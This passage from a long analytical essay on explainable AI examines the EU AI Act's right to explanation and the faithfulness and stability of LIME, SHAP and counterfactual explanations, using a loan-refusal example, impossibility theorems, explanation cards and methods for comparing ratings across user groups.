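The amendment did not postpone Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the remaining provisions apply unless the amendment delayed them, which would include Article 86. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system for an applicant to ask about.

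The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that kept its existing scoring model might therefore not have to answer a request under Article 86 even in 2028. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated or drew strongly on an automated score.

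## Whether the explanation is true to the model

Suppose the bank writes to the refused applicant, "If you had had savings, you would have got the loan." The sentence is easy to read and suggests something the applicant can do, but it is false, because savings alone would raise the score only to 40. It would still do as well as the true sentence about a stable income in a test of clarity or user control that didn't check explanations against the model.

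Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when nothing important has changed, such as when someone reruns the software or the applicant is a month older. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since software can return the same wrong explanation every time. But if two runs give contradictory accounts of one decision, at least one account is wrong.

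A clear but false explanation can score well on a rating that omits these properties. Alkhateeb and Solaiman's definition of "high" covers only clarity, detail and user control. Mestre and colleagues count fidelity in their developer score but not in their user score, so a method that gave cardholders simple, practical but false advice could get a perfect user score. Fidelity should matter at least as much for cardholders as for developers, because cardholders, unlike developers, can't check an explanation against the model.

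*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but useless. The paper calls an explanation informative if it lets a reader who already knows the prediction and the type of model rule out some of the ways the model might treat other cases.

### LIME: repeated runs and the width of the neighbourhood

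LIME fits its simple model to a random sample of altered cases, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different weights. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test in which LIME was run 100 times on one randomly chosen case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run listed the five most important features, and the lists varied.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) offers one check of whether repeated LIME runs pick the same features and another of whether each feature gets similar weights. LIME can pass the first and fail the second, for example if every run picks savings but one gives it a weight of 10 and the next a weight of 30.

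*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests the easy remedy of fixing the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sampling, so that every run gives the same result. This hides the variation but doesn't remove it. If another seed would have ranked savings above income, the applicant's letter still depends on luck. Drawing a larger sample is a better remedy because it reduces the variation.

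A larger sample does not settle how wide the neighbourhood should be. In the loan example, changing only the width moved LIME's weight for savings from 20 to 30. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is about 1.1 for two features and 3.4 for twenty. This width does not depend on how the model behaves, so the model may be far from a straight line over that distance. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that data with categories often contain sudden jumps, where it is unclear what a straight-line approximation would mean.

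*OptiLIME* (2020) searches for the settings that give the most stable explanation while keeping an adequate fit near the case. The fit matters because a very wide neighbourhood can give stable weights that no longer describe how the model behaves near that case. Developers would have to repeat the search for each model. In tests for *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability on a data set with one type of model was only loosely correlated with its stability on the same data set with another type (0.43).

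### SHAP: stable numbers and unrealistic applicants

SHAP varies much less between runs than LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran SHAP, LIME and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 cases from four data sets and counted how many of the top features each method ranked in a reliable order. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, LIME matched SHAP's count in none of the cases on two data sets and in 16% and 36% on the others.

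Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, also found LIME to be 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP, using census data on 120 people. The two methods had unequal computing budgets, which may explain part of the gap.

Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people kept the same prediction while SHAP's figure for age moved by more than reruns would normally explain. SHAP's reruns differ so little that even a small shift can exceed that variation, and the ranking of the features hardly changed. Patel shows that the new figures are correct SHAP values for a slightly different age and baseline. A reader who takes the number for age as a fact about the decision can't tell that it also depends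 on how the ages were stored.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Each of the three SHAP explanations of the refusal would give the same numbers if the bank reran it, but savings count for 30 points in one and nothing in another.

A deeper problem is that the usual version of SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's, so it scores combinations of features that may never occur. It assumes that features are independent, and Hashemi and colleagues consider this assumption the main concern about SHAP.

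Suppose again that half of the bank's past applicants had both features and half had neither. SHAP then gave the refused applicant −20 for income and −15 for savings. Now suppose the bank changes the score for someone with only savings from 40 to 0. No such person has ever applied, so every past applicant keeps the same score and decision. But the refused applicant's SHAP values become −30 and −5, because SHAP also uses the model's score for a combination of features that no past applicant had.

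Günther and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple models in which two features always have the same value. In that case, SHAP values give no information about how the model treats real cases beyond the prediction itself.

Filling the gaps only from matching applicants avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can attribute part of the score to a feature the model ignores. If the bank's model ignored savings and gave 70 points for income, this version of SHAP would split the refused applicant's shortfall equally between the two, assigning −17.5 to each, because savings and income always go together in the data.

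### Counterfactuals: true at one point

A counterfactual is the easiest of the three explanations to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed inputs and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the counterfactual is true, but only for that exact set of inputs.

Günther and colleagues call any input with a different result a weak counterfactual, and the one nearest the original input a strong counterfactual. A strong counterfactual describes a whole region, because every input closer to the original must get the original decision. If the model can be arbitrarily complicated, a weak counterfactual gives no information about the inputs around it. Most software searches by trial and improvement and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest input, so people usually receive weak counterfactuals.

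The nearest counterfactual tends to lie right on the edge of approval, so a small change in the model can make it wrong. In the loan example, a stable income brings the score to exactly 50. If the bank retrained its model and that score fell to 49, everyone who had followed the advice would be refused. Advice based on a score some way past the threshold would be more likely to hold after retraining, but the applicant would have to do more to follow it.

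Small changes in a person's features can also completely change the advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) illustrates this with a model that refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. The shortest way out is to the right for a person just right of the centre, and to the left for a person just left of it. For a person exactly at the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, so there are infinitely many equally valid counterfactuals.

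This variety helps to explain DiCE's results in the tests by Conti and colleagues. They treated its output as importance scores for the features, and it was the least stable of the three methods. With the random forest, randomly assigned scores did at least as well as DiCE's in 34% to 96% of cases, depending on the data set. Each counterfactual can still be true even when the ranking is unstable, since the search may find a different true one each time. But a customer who asks twice and gets different advice might reasonably doubt both answers.

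### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often run several methods on the same prediction, partly in the hope that one will confirm another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They counted methods as disagreeing when they picked different top features, ranked them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not mind if only the numbers differed, because LIME's and SHAP's numbers measure different things.

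Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement. If two explanations share three of their top five features, their feature agreement is 0.6. If only one of those three has the same position in both lists, the rank agreement is 0.2. The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

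Agreement tended to fall as the number of features grew and was often lower for neural networks than for simpler models. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But LIME and SHAP largely agreed on photographs divided into a few regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Some chose the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Fourteen had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

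SHAP and LIME may give conflicting explanations that are both correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline while LIME estimates the effect of a change. A developer who knows this can choose the one that fits their question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare developers some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that both score unrealistic combinations of feature values can be wrong in the same way. The researchers recommend using explanations alongside other checks.

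### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better software can fix some of these faults, but two theorems from 2022 show that others follow from what people ask of an explanation.

#### Attributions and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a reader who wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed a little. Its theorem applies to SHAP and other attribution methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own.

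The theorem also assumes that

- the feature can vary continuously around the case;
- the baseline includes some values outside the range the reader is asking about;
- the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks can.

Suppose the reader looks only at the attributions and must decide whether the score rises or falls as income increases. Let a be the reader's lowest chance of being right across all the models in which it rises, and b the lowest chance across all those in which it falls. The theorem states that

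a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single feature, such as income. Completeness then makes the attribution equal to the person's score minus the average score. Suppose two models both give an applicant 50 and have an average score of 60, so the attribution is −10 in both. Near this applicant's income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls, but the averages still match because the models' scores also differ among people with quite different incomes. The attribution is therefore the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

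The theorem does not cover the loan example, where both features are yes-or-no, and SHAP describes a purely linear model correctly. The theorem also describes the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard data sets. In almost all the tests, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it at all. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results fit the 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people judged the effect of increasing a feature far more accurately with LIME than with SHAP.

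Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For a model with ten features and an output that cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the sensitivities that matter, without false alarms. A developer can easily do this for a small model.

#### Useful advice and stable advice

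Fokkema and colleagues proved that two reasonable demands on an explanation can conflict. The first is that it should provide recourse, which means pointing in a direction that leads to the desired result whenever the person can reach that result by a change within their means. The second is robustness, which they define as continuity, so that a tiny change in the person's data never changes the explanation abruptly.

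The result applies when people can move only a limited distance from their present data and their satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change. Some people must start out dissatisfied, but a different output could satisfy them, and the range of possible data must extend further than any one person can move. Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method meets both demands. The result also covers counterfactuals, because the change they suggest is also a direction.

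Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its score is x². Everyone wants to raise their score by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Anyone above 0.75 has to increase x, anyone below −0.75 has to decrease it, and those in between can do either. An explanation that changes smoothly from "decrease" to "increase" must pass through zero somewhere in the middle, and the person at that point gets no direction, although either would have worked.

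Some models avoid this problem. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse and robustness are compatible if, for example, the approved cases form a single region without dents or holes and people can change any feature. But because a simple square is enough to cause the conflict, they expect it in most models used in practice.

If only one demand can be met, they would choose recourse. They also suggest getting around the theorem by reporting every direction that works. The person in the middle would learn that both left and right are possible, and a neighbour's set would look similar. This gives a mathematical reason for showing people several counterfactuals, in addition to the differences in their preferences.

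### Who can check an explanation

Developers can test an explanation by rerunning LIME with other seeds and kernel widths, trying several SHAP baselines, comparing methods, and entering a counterfactual into the model. They also know facts about the model that make explanations more informative. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees whose depth has a known limit, and a developer can look up the depth.

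Domain experts usually see only the output, which they can compare with what they know. A doctor who reads that a serious illness lowered a patient's risk will suspect a mistake, but can't tell whether it is in the model or the explanation. This comparison also fails when a false explanation sounds plausible. If the model relied on the brand of scanner and the explanation pointed to the patient's age, the doctor might see nothing wrong.

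Lay users usually can't check whether an explanation is true to the model. An applicant who is refused a loan receives one explanation, can't run the model, and doesn't know how lenders normally weigh savings. The applicant could test a counterfactual by following it, but would find out whether it worked only after a year of effort. Independent auditors could help, although Günther and colleagues cite research showing that auditing local explanations afterwards is hard. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations to make a biased model look harmless, so lay users have to trust that the bank is honest as well as that its software works.

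These differences matter for the main reply to this criticism, which is that an imperfect explanation can still be useful for a limited purpose. Günther and colleagues themselves accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional misleading result may do little harm. In the 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME helped people spot the worse of two classifiers. The theorems also concern guarantees over whole families of models, whereas a developer needs only a hint worth following up.

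The reply is convincing for developers, who can discard a bad hint after a few minutes of testing. It is weaker for a doctor deciding on treatment or an applicant planning the next year, because they may act on the explanation without checking it. For them, the reply holds only if someone states the explanation's limits in words they can use.

### Explanation cards

In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards to do this. A card accompanies a single explanation and states which conclusions the reader may draw from it. The fact sheets of 2019 describe a method in general and can include a warning that LIME may be unstable, while a card reports how stable the particular explanation is. The provider does the extra calculations, so the reader no longer has to know what could go wrong.

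Their first example, for a loan applicant, uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank has refused the loan and suggests opening a savings account and saving 100 German marks. The card then covers three things an applicant might otherwise take for granted.

| What the applicant might assume | What the card states |
|---|---|
| Saving more than the target will also work. | True for any amount above 100 marks. |
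| The advice will still hold if other things change. | Housing and other loans make no difference. Opening a checking account cancels the guarantee, and a new job or more dependants may change the decision. |
| Similar people get the same advice. | True for applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. |

The bank can make these statements because it has the model and can find the region in which the decision stays the same. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual is informative if the approval extends to a region around it, or if the same change works for everyone in a region around the applicant. Knowing only that a larger change would also work is not enough. The region could still be too small to be useful, so the card gives its size.

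The second example is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and SHAP gives age a value of −0.22. A common type of chart plots the SHAP value of age against age for many patients. Dots that rise with age don't guarantee that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at 53, but the doctor will probably conclude that it would. In one case, the dots rise but the patient's predicted risk falls with age, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

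The SHAP card covers the 50 most similar patients. For each of them, the software varies only the age and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the chart as a fair guide to how age affects the prediction for these patients. If they are far apart, the doctor can see that the chart does not show that effect.

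A theorem supports the approach. If each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature among these patients, adding up the features' separate effects approximates the model well for them. The mean squared error is at most d²ε, where d is the number of features and ε limits how much each SHAP value varies because of the other features. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, which allows a typical error of 0.1, or ten percentage points if the model predicts a probability.

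A card for a loan applicant should also state that the explanation applies only to the bank's current model, because a region of stability doesn't guarantee that the explanation will still hold after retraining.

Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies meet the transparency rules of the EU AI Act. They acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the counterfactual card, and that each combination of method and use needs its own design. They have not yet tested with users whether the cards prevent the misunderstandings they describe. A card also makes an explanation longer, and the FCA's experiment showed that extra information about a model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

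## What qualitative ratings can and cannot compare across user groups

Each column of Alkhateeb and Solaiman's table compares explanation methods for one kind of reader. They rate LIME high for developers and low for lay users, which suggests that LIME suits developers better. That conclusion compares two kinds of reader across a row, and it depends on five premises.

| Premise | How it could fail in the loan example |
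|---|---|
| The labels mean the same for both groups. | "High" means useful for finding faults when the reader is a developer, but easy to read when the reader is an applicant. |
| Both groups have the same task. | The developer is looking for errors in the data, while the applicant wants to know what to change. |
| Researchers used the same measure. | They tested the developer's predictions but only asked the applicant whether the explanation was clear. |
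| Both groups saw the same presentation. | The developer saw a chart and the applicant saw a sentence. |
| The raters are reliable. | A different rater would have chosen "moderate". |

If any of these premises is false, the labels can differ even when LIME serves both groups equally well. The table's legend has gaps, so the meaning of the labels is already in doubt.

### What the order of the labels can settle

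Low, moderate and high form an ordinal scale, meaning the levels have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Averaging the ratings requires choosing those distances, and that choice can determine the result.

Suppose three raters judge two explanation methods for loan applicants. All three rate method A "moderate", while two rate method B "low" and the third rates it "high".

| Numbers for low, moderate, high | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average |
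|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1.67 | A |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.00 | 2.33 | B |

Both sets of numbers keep the labels in order. The second would be reasonable if "moderate" meant that applicants could read the explanation and "high" meant that they could also act on it. The same method comes out ahead on average under every such coding only if it has at least as many ratings at or above each level. A has more ratings of moderate or better (three against one), but B has more highs (one against none). The median, or middle rating, is "moderate" for A and "low" for B whichever numbers are used, so it avoids the problem.

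Comparing groups often means comparing how much an explanation improved each group's scores. This is even harder than comparing the scores themselves, because the answer can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose an explanation raises developers' test scores from 90% to 95% and applicants' from 50% to 70%. Applicants gain more percentage points (20 against 5), but developers eliminate a larger share of their errors (50% against 40%).

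*Discourse on measurement* describes the same difficulty in memory research. Two experimental conditions may have additive effects on the strength of a memory. But they can seem to interact in a recall test, because how often people recall something doesn't rise in proportion to memory strength.

Some patterns survive a change of units. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that re-coding the values can make unequal differences equal unless the lines on the graph cross. The lines would cross if developers did better with SHAP than with counterfactuals and applicants did better with counterfactuals than with SHAP. Any re-coding that keeps the scores in order would preserve this reversal. This applies to the plotted values themselves, such as medians or percentages of correct answers, but re-coding individual ratings can still reverse the order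 of their averages, as it did for methods A and B.

### What the weights can change

Combining several criteria into one rating also requires choosing how to combine them. The next table uses invented scores from 1 to 3 for how well two methods serve one group.

| Method | Clarity | Detail | User control | Total with equal weights | Total with detail counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
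| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Counterfactuals | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The methods tie if detail has triple weight. A table that gives only each method's final label doesn't show which weights produced it, or whether they were the same for developers and lay users.

One way to weight the criteria for judging an explanation method is to ask people how important each one is. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with financial investment experience. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria on a scale from 1 to 5 in situations such as auditing a model or deciding whether to follow its recommendation. Liao and colleagues suggest multiplying a method's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance in the situation, then adding up the results.

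The specialists' ratings changed sensibly with the situation. They rated completeness, or how much of the model's workings an explanation covers, at 4.37 for auditing but only 3.11 for decisions. When their ratings for comprehensibility, completeness and actionability are used to weight the invented scores for clarity, detail and control, respectively, counterfactuals score higher than LIME, by 24.0 to 18.8 for auditing and 26.8 to 18.1 for decisions.

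The weights barely affect the result here because the importance ratings are so close together. LIME would score highest only if the weight for detail exceeded the weight for clarity plus twice the weight for user control, and the specialists' average ratings all lie between about 2.4 and 4.6, which is too narrow a range for that. Using the ratings directly as weights also assumes that a criterion marked "not important" deserves a fifth of the weight of one marked "very important". The importance ratings are also ordinal, so someone could defend much steeper weights.

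### A different test for each group

In 2019, Ribera and Lapedriza proposed measuring success differently for each group. For developers, they suggested completeness tests that cover different scenarios. For domain experts, they suggested tests of comprehension and performance and a survey of trust, and for lay users, satisfaction questionnaires. They reasoned that an explanation with one audience and one purpose is easier to evaluate because the evaluator can choose a measure that suits both.

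Qualitative ratings can help in choosing a method within a user group, but they can't compare groups whose results have no common unit. Suppose LIME reproduces 90% of a model's decisions in the developers' test and scores 3.5 out of 5 for satisfaction among applicants. These results don't show which group LIME serves better. Rating them "high" and "moderate" makes them look comparable, even though they measure different things.

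Satisfaction ratings are also a doubtful test for lay users. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who considered ratings from experts more useful because lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the explanation's quality. The FCA's experiment found a similar gap between confidence and performance.

The 2021 experiment *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* compared explanations based on Shapley values, counterfactuals and a third type called transparent, and its results depended on whether people rated themselves or were tested. People felt they understood the transparent explanation better than the Shapley one, but they scored higher on tests of understanding with the Shapley one. Explanations also made people feel more able to act, but barely changed their scores on tests of that ability.

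In the same experiment, counterfactuals did not significantly improve understanding, and they may have made people worse at predicting outcomes than having no explanation. The paper suggests counterfactuals draw attention to the features people can change and away from the rest. A researcher who gave developers a test and applicants a questionnaire could therefore find a difference between the groups that came entirely from using different measures.

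To compare the groups, researchers need to add at least one question that everyone answers. For example, "Would savings alone have been enough to get the loan?" has the same right answer for a developer, a loan officer and an applicant, so the percentage of correct answers can be compared across groups. Researchers could ask it alongside the separate tests that Ribera and Lapedriza propose.

### Tasks and presentations that differ between groups

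Even with a common measure, researchers often give experts and lay people different tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that studies of data analysts or domain experts reported that users want a system to specify its analytical methods, while studies of lay people reported the opposite. The survey also found that people diagnosing a problem wanted control over the system, while those making a forecast wanted only explanations. If experts mostly diagnose and lay people mostly read forecasts, the task may explain part of the apparent effect of expertise. Chen and colleagues drew all their participants from the same pool of online workers, and changing the task still reversed the order of LIME and SHAP.

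Presentation can have as large an effect as the reader's background. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, showed five laypeople and two doctors explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. The first version had only SHAP charts. The second added text that a language model had written from the charts. For the third, the language model also received information about what the blood tests measured and what the prediction was for. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they thought they understood each version.

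| Version | Laypeople | Doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts only | 1.55 | 3.25 | 1.70 |
| Charts and general text | 2.64 | 3.90 | 1.26 |
| Charts and text with medical context | 3.28 | 4.20 | 0.92 |

Laypeople who read the text with medical context rated their understanding about as highly as doctors who saw only the charts. All three versions of the explanation used SHAP, so a table could show SHAP suiting doctors far better than patients, or both equally well, depending on which versions it compared. The figures are only an illustration because there were just two doctors, and a one-point change in one doctor's answer would have moved their average for that question by half a point.

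Some readers can't use certain explanation formats at all. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanation methods with people, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. SHAP and LIME explanations usually appear as charts, so a bank can learn little about what to send a blind applicant from a rating for "lay users" based on such studies.

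### Whether raters agree

A single set of ratings can't show how much depends on who did the rating. Suppose a second researcher fills in the same seven ratings as Alkhateeb and Solaiman, also using four highs, two moderates and one low, and agrees with them on five of the seven. That is 71% agreement, but two people who distributed those labels at random would agree on about 43%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

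kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (5/7 − 3/7) / (1 − 3/7) = 0.5, halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Kappa counts a disagreement between high and low the same as one between high and moderate. A weighted version counts wider disagreements more heavily, but the person using it has to choose the weights, which again means choosing distances between the levels.

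Raters often have to judge what would suit someone else. One of the ten software experts quoted in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection* thought that the SHAP plot would be "much more confusing" than LIME's to someone without machine-learning expertise, but also that text highlighted with SHAP gave better insight into the model. The first opinion is a guess about other people, while the second comes from the expert's own experience, and a table of ratings can easily mix the two.

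Guesses about other readers may not be reliable. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used a language model to write explanations of task plans for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts, then asked participants which kind of reader each explanation was for. In a case study about construction, participants were right about half the time. In one about agriculture, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23% of those for non-experts. The language model may have been bad at writing for non-experts, in which case the labels on the explanations were no more trustworthy than the participants' guesses.

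High agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings were right, either. Two researchers who both assume that lay users can't read SHAP values will agree on a rating of "low", even if neither has tested that assumption with lay users.

### Whether a questionnaire works the same way in each group

Asking the readers themselves removes the guesswork, but two groups may use the same questionnaire differently. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying opinion give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of one person's answer to one question is

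answer = a + b × satisfaction + random variation

Here, satisfaction is the opinion the researchers want to measure, b is how strongly the answer depends on it, and a is the question's starting level. Suppose a developer and an applicant are asked whether an explanation contains enough detail. Both have a satisfaction of 3, and b is 1 for both. Developers know what the explanation leaves out, so their a is −0.5, while the applicants' is 0.5. On average, such developers will answer 2.5 and such applicants 3.5, so the researchers would see a one-point gap between two equally satisfied groups.

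Researchers test for invariance in steps. They check that the same questions belong together in each group, then that each question's loading (how much its rating changes with the quality being measured, such as trust) is the same across groups, then that its intercept (the expected rating at a fixed baseline level of that quality) is the same. Comparing the groups' averages requires all three. If only a few questions fail the last check, researchers can let the intercepts of those questions differ between groups and still compare the averages using the rest.

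*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports these checks for a questionnaire about trust in AI. The questionnaire passed all of them for men and women, so their averages can be compared directly. Between nationalities, the questions grouped together in the same way and b was the same, but a differed for some questions, and the researchers had to allow for this. If nationality can shift a, the starting level, for a question about trust, expertise could plausibly do the same for a question about detail.

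#### Recent work on explanation scales

Many studies of explanations use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The same paper recommends a trust scale and argues that it is reliable because its questions resemble those of an older scale that had proved reliable. This resemblance is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that developers and loan applicants interpret the questions the same way.

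Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the System Causability Scale, a ten-question measure of explanation quality, into Italian. They dropped one question because it scored too low for relevance. They checked the questions' content and wording, which is an earlier step than testing for invariance. The Italian version has nine questions, so its total scores can't be compared directly with those from the English one.

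*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reports a larger project with 1,440 participants. The scale measures whether people understand the features in a table of data, which matters for both SHAP and LIME. An applicant who doesn't know what "revolving utilisation" means can't learn much from its attribution, however well the chart is designed. Researchers could use such a scale to tell whether lay users struggle with an explanation method or with the feature names.

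In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach separately measure how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need. This distinction would help when comparing ratings across user groups. A developer and an applicant may find an explanation equally transparent, but it could meet the applicant's needs and fall far short of the developer's. The applicant might then rate it "high" and the developer "low", even though they agree about what it shows.

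*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) raises doubts about using questionnaires to measure several criteria. The study compared explanations that highlighted words with explanations that used sentences, both showing why a model had flagged a review as fake. The 166 participants made 996 comparisons, covering satisfaction, understandability, trust and three other qualities, and clearly preferred the sentences. But their answers about satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so the two sets of questions measured almost the same thing.

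The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answers to every question. The questions within each set were consistent with each other, so an ordinary reliability check would not have revealed the problem. If a halo effect also influenced ratings of clarity, detail and user control, a rating that combined the three would count one general impression three times.

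### Giving every method to every group

To find out whether different readers need different methods, researchers can give each method to some people in every group, with the same task and the same presentation. They then test for an interaction, which means that the difference between the methods depends on the group. For SHAP and counterfactuals, the interaction is

(SHAP − counterfactuals, among developers) − (SHAP − counterfactuals, among lay users)

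The next table shows two sets of invented results for a test in which readers predict the bank's decisions.

| | Developers, SHAP | Developers, counterfactuals | Lay users, SHAP | Lay users, counterfactuals | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0 points |
| Result 2 | 80% | 70% | 40% | 60% | 30 points |

A low rating for one group doesn't show that another method would serve that group better. In Result 1, developers do much better with SHAP than lay users do, so a table might rate SHAP high for developers and low for lay users. Lay users find the test harder with either explanation, but they still do better with SHAP than with the other method. Only Result 2 gives the bank a reason to use different methods for different readers.

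Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting an equally large difference between methods in one group. If the four combinations of method and user group have equal numbers of people and equally variable scores, the margin of error for the interaction is about 1.4 times the margin for that difference, so reaching the same precision takes about twice as many people in each combination.

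#### How many studies could make the comparison

Few published studies could support such a test. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) had tested their methods with people. This is probably an undercount, because they looked for human studies only among papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such testing, but they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%.

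The quality of these studies also varied. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and some had only two or three domain experts. Others asked people little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was obviously worse.

Most studies also test only one kind of reader. Of the 79 that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, 29 concentrated on domain experts and 33 on general users, while 17 included both technical and non-technical people. Using the 62 single-group studies to compare experts with general users means comparing results from different studies, which probably had different tasks and measures. The review left out studies that tested only developers, so it has no matching set of studies for them. SHAP appeared in 33 studies and LIME in 30, but counterfactuals in no more than nine.

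#### Studies that come close

The 2024 robot study by Ehsan and colleagues has the right design for comparing user groups, although it did not test SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. The AI students and the online workers all judged the same three robots. The researchers confirmed with a test that the groups differed in their knowledge of AI, and found no significant difference in age or education. Participants also ranked the robots, which avoids the problem of groups using words like "high" differently.

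The ranking of the robots depended on the group. The online workers found the robot that only announced its moves about as understandable as the one that gave reasons, while the students did not. The odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice as great among the online workers. The rankings don't show whether a person understood any of the robots, because someone who understood none still had to put one first. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show which robot's moves people would have predicted best.

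*Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods* (Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) covers methods closer to those in the published tables. Sixty people, mostly AI novices, read about a fictional applicant to graduate school. They rated LIME, SHAP for that applicant, SHAP for the whole model, and a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. They rated each on a scale from 1 to 7 for criteria including understandability, usefulness and satisfaction.

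Experts viewed the global SHAP chart favourably and novices did not, and the differences in satisfaction and informativeness were significant. But novices rated the partial dependence plot higher than experts did, so they weren't simply giving lower ratings to everything. This is the best evidence here that ratings of a method can depend on the reader's expertise. It also counts against the assumption that novices need explanations of single cases, because their favourite explanation was a global one.

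Aechtner and colleagues found that participants' answers to different questions about a method became more alike from the first method in the questionnaire to the last. Participants may have been forming a general impression as they went on, or getting tired. Showing the methods in a different order to each person would have helped separate these effects from the merits of the methods. The study also used a single case, included no counterfactuals and didn't check whether anyone had read the charts correctly.

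The choice of groups can also hide an interaction. In most tables, everyone in the 2023 study by Jalali and colleagues would count as a developer, although the better method depended on their experience. Dhar and colleagues similarly point out that a senior developer may follow low-level metrics that a new team member can't.

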